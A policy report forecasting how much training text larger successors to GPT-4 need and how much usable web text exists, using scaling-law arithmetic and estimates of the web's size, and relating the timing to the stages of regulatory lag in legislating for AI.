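# When enough data exists to train the successors to GPT-4, and what slow legislation means for policy design

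## Training data, model generations and regulatory lag

Large language models learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. Much of their improvement since 2019 has come from increasing the training data, model size and computation together. However, the supply of public text written by people is finite. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues expect the largest training runs to use up this supply sometime between 2026 and 2032 if past trends continue.

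Legislators have begun to regulate the largest models, but a statute usually takes years to go from first proposal to enforceable duties. Drafters are therefore writing rules for models that do not exist yet, and need to estimate how large those models will be and when they will arrive. A forecast of training data helps with both estimates.

### What goes into a training run

A language model processes text as tokens, which are mostly whole words or fragments of words. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that an English token averages about 0.8 of a word. The exact count depends on the software that splits the text, but common versions give similar results. The size of a training set is the number of tokens in it. Training on the same set twice doubles the number of tokens the model processes, but not the size of the set.

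Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training changes them to improve the model's predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up only about 700 gigabytes on a disc, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025).

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures how fast a chip works. A high-end graphics card running at full speed for a year completes about 10^21 FLOP. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take that card about 18,000 years.

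Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a dataset of trillions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model using chosen examples, human ratings of its answers, and tasks that software can score, such as mathematics or programming. Pretraining uses up the world's public text. Post-training uses much less material, most of it made for the purpose, so a developer can spend heavily on it without needing more text from the web.

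Larger models have needed more text because they have more parameters, which give them more capacity to record patterns. A large model trained on too little text overfits, meaning that it learns the peculiarities of those passages and does worse on new ones. A small model, however, soon stops gaining much from additional text. A developer with more compute therefore does best by using some of it for a larger model and some for a larger training set. Experiments from 2022 put the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter. This implies that the training set grows with roughly the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute calls for about ten times the text.

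Training sets have grown very quickly. Our World in Data puts GPT-2's, in 2019, at 4 billion tokens and GPT-4's, in 2023, at almost 13 trillion, which is more than 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia. OpenAI does not report the figure for GPT-4. Villalobos and colleagues also arrive at about 13 trillion, but they infer it from an estimate of the compute, assuming that OpenAI kept to the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter.

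### What counts as a successor to GPT-4

"Successor to GPT-4" can mean the next product name, a training run larger by some factor, or a model that is better by some amount. Until about 2024, new names, larger training runs and better models coincided closely enough that few people needed to distinguish these meanings, but they no longer coincide so closely.

Model names are the easiest to check but the least useful for forecasting, because their numbers do not record size. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. By November 2026 the name had reached GPT-6.2 Astra, a model included in a test that appears in *Our latest work*, the publication list of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and the computing behind them. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5,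 and that GPT-4.5 was likely an earlier attempt at a model to be called GPT-5. A forecast of "the data needed for GPT-5" would therefore have depended on which of the two models OpenAI gave that name.

Each whole-number step in the GPT series used about 100 times more training compute than the last until GPT-5, which was the first exception, partly because of a shortage of chips. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that a training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have occupied about 800,000 of the standard chips of the day for months. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of that year, and it needed many of those to serve its customers.

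Ability is what most people care about, but it is the hardest of the three to use as a unit. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability is not fixed. In a rough illustration from Epoch AI's analysts, new post-training methods let a developer take a model that cost $20 million to pretrain and match one that cost $200 million, with the same $2 million spent on post-training. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 6. Ability also has no single scale. The *International AI Safety Report* describes current systems as "jagged", excellent on some hard tests and poor at some simple tasks, so the size of any gain depends on the choice of test.

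This report therefore uses compute from here on, measured in multiples of GPT-4's training run. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses the same unit to describe a Microsoft site in Atlanta that could complete 23 such runs a month. The baseline is an estimate. According to leaked figures reported by Transformer, OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the chip's top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, that would come to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but large training runs of that period achieved perhaps a third of top speed, which gives about 2 × 10^25. Villalobos and colleagues use a single rounded figure of 5 × 10^25 for both GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Because data needs grow with the square root of compute, this difference changes the estimate of text needed by a factor of about 1.6, which is small compared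 with the forecast's other uncertainties.

A 10× model is trained with about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a 100× model with about 2 × 10^27. These figures include both pretraining and post-training in the final run. They exclude the experiments that precede the run and the compute of any other model that generated training data for it. Epoch AI's analysts say there is no obvious way to account for the compute of those other models.

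Total training compute, the conventional measure, has become a less reliable guide to how much text a model was trained on. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, but post-training has grown very quickly since then. Two models with equal totals may now have been trained on quite different amounts of text, so the relevant figure is pretraining compute.

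Epoch AI puts the growth of the very largest training runs at about fivefold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase that defines a generation here takes a little under three years, although new product names appear every few months. You considered a 100× step every two years unrealistic, because capacity would have to grow tenfold every year, but thought one every three years might be feasible.

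### The pacing problem

Lawyers and political scientists call the difficulty of legislating for fast-moving technology the "pacing problem". In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) describe it as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, and credit the idea to Gary Marchant and others (2011) and to the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). The *International AI Safety Report* notes that AI systems improve significantly from one month to the next, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

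Bennett Moses is in fact wary of the idea in its popular form. The image of a race treats law and technology as two runners whose positions someone could measure, and hardly anyone who uses the image explains what it would mean for law to draw level. Bennett Moses makes the same complaint in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, and points out that most new devices leave nothing to catch up with. Murder is murder whatever the weapon. A new technology raises a legal problem when it makes possible some conduct that existing rules did not anticipate, and the problem then takes one of four forms:

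- people may want a special law to restrict or encourage the new conduct;
- it may be unclear how an existing rule applies;
- an existing rule may cover too much or too little;
- the reason for an existing rule may have disappeared.

Calls for new duties on the developers of very large models address a problem of the first kind. A problem of the third kind arises when a law already imposes such duties but identifies the models by a measure that no longer tracks their abilities. Solving the first requires a legislature to pass a statute, while an agency with the right powers might fix the third by changing a number.

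From here on, "regulatory lag" means the time between a particular technical change and the date on which a rule that addresses it can be enforced. It makes little sense to measure a single lag between "the law" and "AI" as a whole. The lag may be zero if an existing rule already covers the conduct, and whether a given lag does any harm is a separate question. One of the experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, called the claim that regulation lags innovation old and "not universally true".

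How far legislation appears to lag behind AI depends on what is measured. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents on AI and found that several of the enacted ones had taken more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, with the slowest taking 664 days. It compared this with the gap of less than 100 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-5.1 was a minor release and nothing suggests that it called for a new law, while the 664-day measure was a section on research fellowships at the National Weather Service rather than a rule for AI developers. However, 664 days covers only the time between proposal and enactment, and a complete count would be longer. If a generation means a 100× step, which takes about three years, a legislature that moves at that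 speed is not hopelessly slow. It may still be too slow if most of the gain in ability comes from better methods between one step and the next.

### Five stages of lag

A single figure for regulatory lag doesn't show where the time goes or how to shorten it. For a statute, the lag has five stages, and an outsider can usually date the events that begin and end each one.

| Stage | Begins when | Ends when |
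|---|---|---|
| Recognition | a technical change creates a possible need for a rule | a government or legislator commits to proposing one |
| Drafting | that commitment is public | someone formally introduces a text |
| Passage | the text is before the legislature | the legislature and any required signatory have approved it |
| Application | the text is law | its duties bind the people it covers |
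| Enforcement | the duties bind | an authority has the powers, staff and standards to compel compliance |

Recognition is the hardest of these to assign a date to, because the technical change may be gradual and people will disagree about when it began to matter. The date when a law starts to apply is easy to overlook. The European Union's AI Act, as amended in 2026, applies in general from 2 August 2026, but its main requirements for high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The authorities may not be ready by those dates.

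Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, writes about robots and divides the lag differently, into three intervals: the time it takes to see a change, the time institutions take to respond, and the time before help reaches the affected workers and regions. The first corresponds roughly to recognition, and the second covers the other four stages. The third has no counterpart in the table, which concerns duties on developers and not support for workers. Liu counts the opening of a formal regulatory review as a substantive response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. The definition here is stricter, because the lag lasts until someone can enforce a rule. Under either scheme, Liu's caution applies that a government can respond promptly to everything it sees and still be far behind if it sees only a small part of what is happening.

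### Why the forecast and the law belong together

Suppose that a 100× model is likely in 2030 and that the five stages together take four years. For a rule to be enforceable when the model appears, work on it must begin by 2026, before anyone knows what the model can do. If the data forecast is wrong by two years, the latest safe starting date for legislation is wrong by the same amount.

Several laws also define the models they cover by the size of the training run. Common thresholds are 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's training compute, and 10^26 FLOP, about five times it. Predicting how many models such a law will cover by the time it applies therefore requires a forecast of how fast training runs will grow. A shortage of text could make that forecast wrong by pushing developers towards methods that improve a model without enlarging its training run.

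Training a larger model requires enough text, but also chips, electricity and money, any of which may turn out to be scarcer. The date on which there is enough text for a 100× model is therefore only the earliest possible date for one. Popular accounts tend to confuse this date with the one on which growing training runs exhaust the supply of text.

A forecaster first estimates how much text a model of a given size needs, then how much exists and how much of it a developer may lawfully use. The next step is to account for ways of stretching that supply, such as repeating the text or generating more with other models, since these can change the answer by years. The forecaster can then compare need with supply to estimate a range of dates. The length of the legal process has to be estimated stage by stage from the record of past laws. Subtracting it from the forecast gives the latest time to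 start legislating. The wider the range of forecast dates, the more the text of the rule should leave open for later adjustment.

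## How much data a larger model needs

Forecasters estimate how much text a future model needs by calculating how many tokens would make the best use of its training compute. The weak point of this calculation is the ratio of tokens to parameters, because developers choose it partly for commercial reasons and often go far beyond the 20 tokens per parameter recommended based on experiments in 2022.

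### From compute to tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Roughly two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the next token, and the other four go into working out how to correct the parameter afterwards. If a model has N parameters and processes D tokens, its training compute C is

C = 6ND

In compute-optimal training D = 20N, so N = D/20. Substituting this into the first equation gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

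D = √(20C/6)

Villalobos and colleagues use this equation in the compute-based part of their forecast. For 5 × 10^25 FLOP, their rounded figure for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, 20C/6 is about 1.67 × 10^26. Its square root is 1.29 × 10^13, or about 13 trillion tokens. Dividing by 20 gives a model of about 650 billion parameters. The table repeats the calculation for larger amounts of compute. Its last column assumes ten times as many tokens per parameter, a choice explained below under overtraining.

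| Compute relative to GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters at the 20:1 ratio | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 200 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5 × 10^25 | 0.65 trillion | 13 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 10× | 5 × 10^26 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 129 trillion |
| 100× | 5 × 10^27 | 6.5 trillion | 129 trillion | 408 trillion |
| 1,000× | 5 × 10^28 | 20 trillion | 408 trillion | 1,290 trillion |

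If GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the lower estimate, a model trained with 100 times as much compute needs 82 trillion tokens instead of 129 trillion. All these figures assume a single pass through the training set.

### Where the ratio of 20 comes from

Developers used to train on much less text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into a model 5.5 times larger, with only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI accordingly trained GPT-3 on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Under the 2020 rule, a model trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need about 42 trillion tokens, a third of the figure in the table.

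Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this advice by training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which did best at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which produced a clear low point in the error. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. All three methods indicated that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The 2020 experiments had used the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made small training sets look less effective than they were.

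As a test, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent.

The fitted formula helps to explain why the ratio stays roughly constant. It gives a model's loss L, a measure of its error in predicting text, as

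L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the error from limited model size, and the last is the error from limited data. If the exponents α and β are equal, minimising L for fixed compute gives D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that a ratio of 20 corresponds to B being about 2.85 times A when both exponents are near 0.35. If the exponents differ, the best ratio changes as models grow.

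The original fit contained an error that would have greatly affected a forecast. The fitting software had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods. At that ratio, a 100× model would need about 240 trillion tokens. The corrected fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, and its full formula gives 110 trillion tokens for the 100× model, about 15 per cent less than the simple rule does.

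This estimate still relies on a long extrapolation, because a 100× model would take almost 9,000 times Chinchilla's compute. At that scale, the statistical uncertainty in the corrected exponent alone changes the estimate by about 25 per cent in either direction. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute, which would raise the data requirement, but Besiroglu and colleagues cite work finding that better text lowers the optimal ratio. The decision to overtrain changes the estimate more than any of these factors.

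### Why developers overtrain

The 20:1 ratio accounts only for the compute used in training. Running the finished model also takes about two operations per parameter for every token, and a popular model processes a very large number of tokens. A smaller model uses less compute per token, and more training text can make up for its smaller size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives this as the usual reason for overtraining and cites the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

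Suppose the developer uses k times the optimal ratio, so that D = 20kN. The same substitution as before gives

D = √(20kC/6)

At equal compute, overtraining therefore multiplies the data by √k and divides the model's size by √k. With ten times GPT-4's compute and k = 10, the overtrained model needs about 129 trillion tokens, as much as a compute-optimal model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute. The overtrained model has 650 billion parameters, the same as the model in the first row of the table, so all the extra compute is used to train on more text.

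Overtraining reduces quality surprisingly little. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) fits a curve to the Chinchilla results in which, with compute held constant, loss rises by about 3 per cent at 200 tokens per parameter and 12 per cent at 2,000. If the developer instead holds quality constant, and both exponents in the loss formula are 0.35, training on ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter requires about 57 per cent more training compute and yields a model 60 per cent smaller.

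Overtraining a smaller model instead of training one with 650 billion parameters takes more compute at first, but the smaller model saves that much compute after about 37 trillion tokens of use. OpenAI's models reportedly generated about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or some 46 trillion tokens a year. A model that handled most of that traffic would have made up for the extra training compute in about a year.

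How far to overtrain a model depends on how strongly customers respond to price and quality, which outsiders can only guess. Using a simple model of a profit-maximising developer, Villalobos and colleagues find that plausible assumptions lead to anything from almost no overtraining to a hundredfold. They settle on fivefold as reasonable for leading models, which would raise the 100× requirement to about 290 trillion tokens. They also note that developers overtrain their largest models less because the extra training is so expensive. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the optimum, compared with nearly 100 times for the smallest version.

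### Models that use only some of their parameters

The experiments behind the 20:1 ratio used dense models, which apply every parameter to every token. Most of the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now use a mixture of experts instead. Parts of such a model consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism selects a few of them for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token.

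Training compute depends on the active parameters, so N in C = 6ND should be the active count. It is much less clear whether N in D = 20N should be the active or the total count. The choice makes a large difference for Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and was the largest open-weight model at its release, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* (2026). *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes by Diogenes and Oratis, puts its active parameters at 104 billion. D = 20N therefore gives about 2 trillion training tokens with the active count and 56 trillion with the total count.

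The inactive parameters do contribute something. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a commentary on the earlier model, reports that Moonshot's team consistently reduced the loss by adding experts while holding compute constant. Earlier research found that this benefit shrinks as models grow, but Hoffmann and colleagues point out that those experiments held the number of training tokens constant, which may have understated the benefit. The best ratio for this design, also called a sparse model, is probably well above 20 tokens per active parameter, but nobody has established a general figure to replace the one for dense models.

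Better designs can also make a model more capable without more text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, and attributes the gain to a combination of greater sparsity, other architectural changes, and refined training and data methods. By the formula, a developer who instead achieved the same improvement with 2.5 times the compute would need about 1.6 times the tokens.

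The simplest way to forecast is to calculate compute from the active parameters and let k account for both sparsity and deliberate overtraining. A sparse model can then have a high k even if its developer made the best use of compute.

### What disclosed training sets show

The table below compares the formula with training sets whose sizes the developers have published. The fifth column gives the number of tokens the 20:1 rule would assign to each model's compute, counting only active parameters. The figures for the two DeepSeek models come from the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

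| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens by the formula | Actual ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 0.3 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4.6 trillion | 3.3 |
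| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 5.7 trillion | 5.8 |

Since Chinchilla, the formula has underestimated every one of these training sets by a factor of 3 to 11. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 10^25 FLOP, between a fifth and a half of GPT-4's compute, but two and a half times the text that the formula assigns to GPT-4. The final column is √k, so V4-Pro's k is about 34. With the same k, a 100× model would need roughly 750 trillion tokens. This is a poor central estimate, because part of that k reflects sparsity and developers have tended to overtrain less as training runs become more expensive. But it does show that the 129 trillion in the first table is closer to a minimum than to a prediction.

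Counting total parameters brings V4-Pro close to the rule, at about 21 tokens for each, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 113, so the match looks like a coincidence. The two models have training sets of nearly equal size, although V4-Pro is more than five times as large as Flash. The Llama 3 models show the same pattern. A developer that has assembled a large collection of text has good reason to use it for every model in the family, so small models can reach extreme ratios. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has about 0.9 billion parameters apart from its vocabulary tables, and about 5,700 pretraining tokens for each.

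Published token counts aren't perfectly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026) describes training on 12.5 trillion tokens, using software that can merge several words into one token. It estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with other developers' software. The smallest K2-Horizon model, by contrast, has a smaller vocabulary, which splits the same text into more tokens. These differences are small compared with the effect of overtraining, but they can change which of two similarly sized training sets has the higher token count.

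A forecaster also can't tell from a published total how much of the text people wrote. The American start-up Arcee AI trained its Trinity Large model on more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. DeepSeek, by contrast, filtered automatically generated pages out of its web text, although its collection also includes a large amount of mathematics and computer code. Subtracting an entire training set from the supply of human writing would therefore overstate how much of that supply the developer has used.

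OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally don't publish training-set sizes for their leading models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The sizes given for these models in charts and databases are therefore estimates or leaks, and some were calculated with the same formula that a reader might want to test. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on Epoch AI's records of more than 3,700 models, marks whether each compute figure came from the developer or from an estimate. The evidence from open models may also be biased, because their developers usually have less compute than the market leaders and more reason to make small models perform well.

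### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI had trouble getting enough suitable data for a successor to GPT-4 well before the web was expected to run out. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the company had been working for more than 18 months on GPT-5, code-named Orion. After a test run in mid-2023 went slowly, the researchers decided to change the design and concluded that they needed more varied, high-quality text than the public internet could supply.

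In May 2024 they started another large run, which they expected to last until November. During the run, they discovered that the data was less varied than they had thought, a problem that smaller trial runs had not revealed. They had already spent too much time and money to start again, so they looked for more data while training continued. A six-month run like this could cost around half a billion dollars in computing alone. People close to the project told the newspaper that Orion outperformed OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it.

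This account relies on anonymous sources, and the project had problems with its design as well as its data, so it is weak evidence that a shortage of text was the main cause. It does expose the formula's assumption that the next trillion tokens will be as varied and useful as those in the original experiments. If they are not, a developer could have as many tokens as the formula requires and still not have enough good ones.

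In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would release Orion as GPT-4.5. Many people found the model disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

Epoch AI attributes the smaller training run behind GPT-5 mainly to new post-training methods, which gained more from additional compute than pretraining did. Applying them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken time, because each increase in scale required more experiments and more specially made training tasks. OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release soon, since Anthropic's models were ahead in programming and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model would also have been cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered. OpenAI's total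 spending on research compute was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but less of it went into the final training run. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to apply the new methods at larger scale.

Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. At three times GPT-4's compute, the formula gives a data requirement of 22 trillion tokens. A 2023 forecast for "GPT-5" that assumed the usual hundredfold increase in compute between generations would have given 129 trillion, about six times as much.

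The release of a model called GPT-5 did not show that OpenAI had found 129 trillion tokens, or that a shortage of text no longer mattered. The same forecaster might have drawn either conclusion, which would have been the same mistake in reverse.

In late 2025, You estimated that no developer would complete a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. That is 20 to 50 times GPT-4's compute, depending on the baseline. A run of that size needs about 58 trillion tokens if it is compute-optimal and about 180 trillion with tenfold overtraining.

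## How much text exists and how much of it may be used

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the pages search engines cover hold roughly 500 trillion tokens of text, and that a developer could get the training value of about 300 trillion after discarding poor text and allowing for repeated passes. Either estimate could be wrong by a factor of three or more. Machine-readable refusals by website owners have so far affected less than a tenth of the tokens in whole web collections, a small effect compared with that uncertainty. A rule requiring permission for every text would remove far more.

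### Counting the indexed web

A search engine works from an index, a stored record of the pages it can return. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index from word frequencies. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, and measured how often each appears in a large sample of web pages. They then looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should contain about 250 billion pages.

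Estimates based on the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The counts came from Google's service for programmers, which reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page, so using the search page would have produced a lower estimate.

The length of a typical page comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has been copying web pages since 2008. Its average page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, a byte being roughly one English letter or space. A token takes up about 4 bytes. Therefore

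250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is higher, at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, because the researchers drew each input from a skewed range instead of using a single value. The range for bytes per token is 2 to 5, so 4 is near the top and most of the alternatives imply more tokens. At 3.2 bytes, the geometric mean of 2 and 5, the same multiplication gives about 550 trillion.

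This method assumes that Common Crawl is a fair sample of the web, but Common Crawl may contain too much English. About 45 per cent of its pages are in English, while one survey puts the English share of the whole web at 20 per cent. If the survey is right, the web could be up to 2.25 times as large as the estimate.

The growth rate of the stock is also uncertain. The size of Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade without consistently increasing, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear. Studies suggest that between 2 and 16 per cent of links stop working each year. Villalobos and colleagues put the stock's growth at between 0 and 10 per cent a year.

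Machines write much of the new text, however. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show significant signs of AI authorship. If machines wrote half of all new text and the web grew by 10 per cent a year, the stock of human-written text would grow by only 5 per cent a year. A forecaster can therefore treat that stock as nearly fixed over a few years.

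### Larger and smaller stocks

The indexed web is one possible definition of the data stock. The table gives estimates for the main alternatives, before any adjustment for quality or repetition.

| Stock | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including pages behind logins | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
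| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

The Common Crawl figure is easy to reproduce. The archive has about 75 billion unique URLs, which at 7,000 bytes a page and 4 bytes a token works out to 131 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the whole web from the number of internet users and how much each one writes. User statistics from the large platforms suggested that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. The researchers assumed that the average user writes the same amount every year, so they scaled the total for earlier years by the number of people online at the time. They modelled that number as world population multiplied by the share of people with internet access, which follows an S-shaped curve and passed 50 per cent in 2016. Adding up all the years gives 3,100 trillion tokens, or about ten years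 of writing at the 2024 rate.

This total includes posts that search engines cannot reach, so it only sets an upper limit on the size of the indexed web. That limit makes an indexed web of 5,000 trillion tokens implausible, but it doesn't establish whether the right figure is 200 trillion or 1,000 trillion.

The image and video figures depend on a very rough conversion rate of 30 text tokens per image or second of video. For images, 30 is a compromise between an estimate of about three tokens of useful information and the several hundred tokens that image-processing software typically uses.

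The video estimate also contains an arithmetic error. YouTube users upload about a trillion seconds of video a year, so ten years of video at 30 tokens a second would be 300 trillion tokens, not the 100 trillion stated. YouTube accounts for about 7 per cent of internet traffic, and scaling up by that share gives about 4,300 trillion tokens for all video instead of 1,350 trillion. But most of what a language model could learn from a video may be in the speech. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, or about two to three tokens a second. Even if someone were talking throughout every video, speech would contribute only 300 to 480 trillion tokens.

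### From raw text to effective stock

Much web text does little to improve a model, and there is no standard measure of quality. Villalobos and colleagues count one dataset as better than another if training on the same amount of it produces a better model. They cite a 2023 experiment by Marion and colleagues, who first reduced a sample of Common Crawl to 20 per cent of its size with ordinary filters and deduplication. Discarding half of what remained gave the best model, and adding the rejected half back brought no apparent benefit over repeating the better half. Villalobos and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that a developer can use between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without significantly harming the model.

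This share applies to text without duplicates, but the 510 trillion tokens include every indexed page, and the same article may appear on dozens of sites. If duplicates make up a large part of the index, the adjusted estimate is too high.

The other adjustment raises the total. A model can learn more from a second or third pass through the same text, although each pass helps less than the one before. Villalobos and colleagues assume that repetition multiplies the value of the text by 3 to 5. The experiments they rely on suggested that the multiplier could reach 15 at most, but only with far more passes than developers normally use.

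With a share of 20 per cent and a multiplier of 3, the calculation is

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

This matches the effective stock in Villalobos and colleagues' summary for Epoch AI, which has a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their full paper uses about 400 trillion, which corresponds to a multiplier of just under 4. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

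| Input | Central value | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 510 trillion | 130 trillion → 78 trillion | 2,100 trillion → 1,260 trillion |
| Share kept | 20% | 10% → 153 trillion | 40% → 612 trillion |
| Value of repetition | 3× | 1× (a single pass) → 102 trillion | 5× → 510 trillion |

The size of the index matters most, since its plausible values alone change the answer by a factor of 16. If every input were at the top of its range, the effective stock would be 4,200 trillion tokens, but the three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

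The useful number for questions of permission is 102 trillion tokens, the amount of good text before repetition. A developer can repeat a licensed book just as well as a web page, so it makes sense to compare the amounts of licensed and web text before multiplying to account for repetition.

The sizes of actual training sets offer a rough check on how much of Common Crawl, the main public archive, is usable. Keeping 20 per cent of it would leave 26 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained its V4 models on 32 to 33 trillion. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepSeek also collected mathematics and computer code, but it suggests that a share much below 20 per cent would be too pessimistic. It also suggests that the largest known training sets already exceed the good text in Common Crawl.

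### Why the 2022 estimate was only 10 trillion

The first version of the study, in 2022, estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that good training data was an even mixture of web text and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Because curated text is scarce, this assumption kept the estimate low.

Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models benefit from training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five, to between 100 and 250 trillion, which is close to the new figure.

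The thirtyfold increase therefore came from a change in which text people consider worth training on, and had little to do with growth in the web. That view could change again. Orion's difficulties suggest that it may now be too generous, at least for a developer that needs varied text and not just more of it.

### Websites that refuse crawlers

A crawler is a program that automatically visits and copies web pages. Website owners can ask particular crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Few owners had reason to name an AI developer's crawler until August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would follow these instructions.

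*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites behind three large training collections. It counted a token as restricted if its website completely barred the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive. The restricted share rose from about 1 per cent of tokens in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent in April 2024. Among the almost 4,000 websites that were the largest sources, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year.

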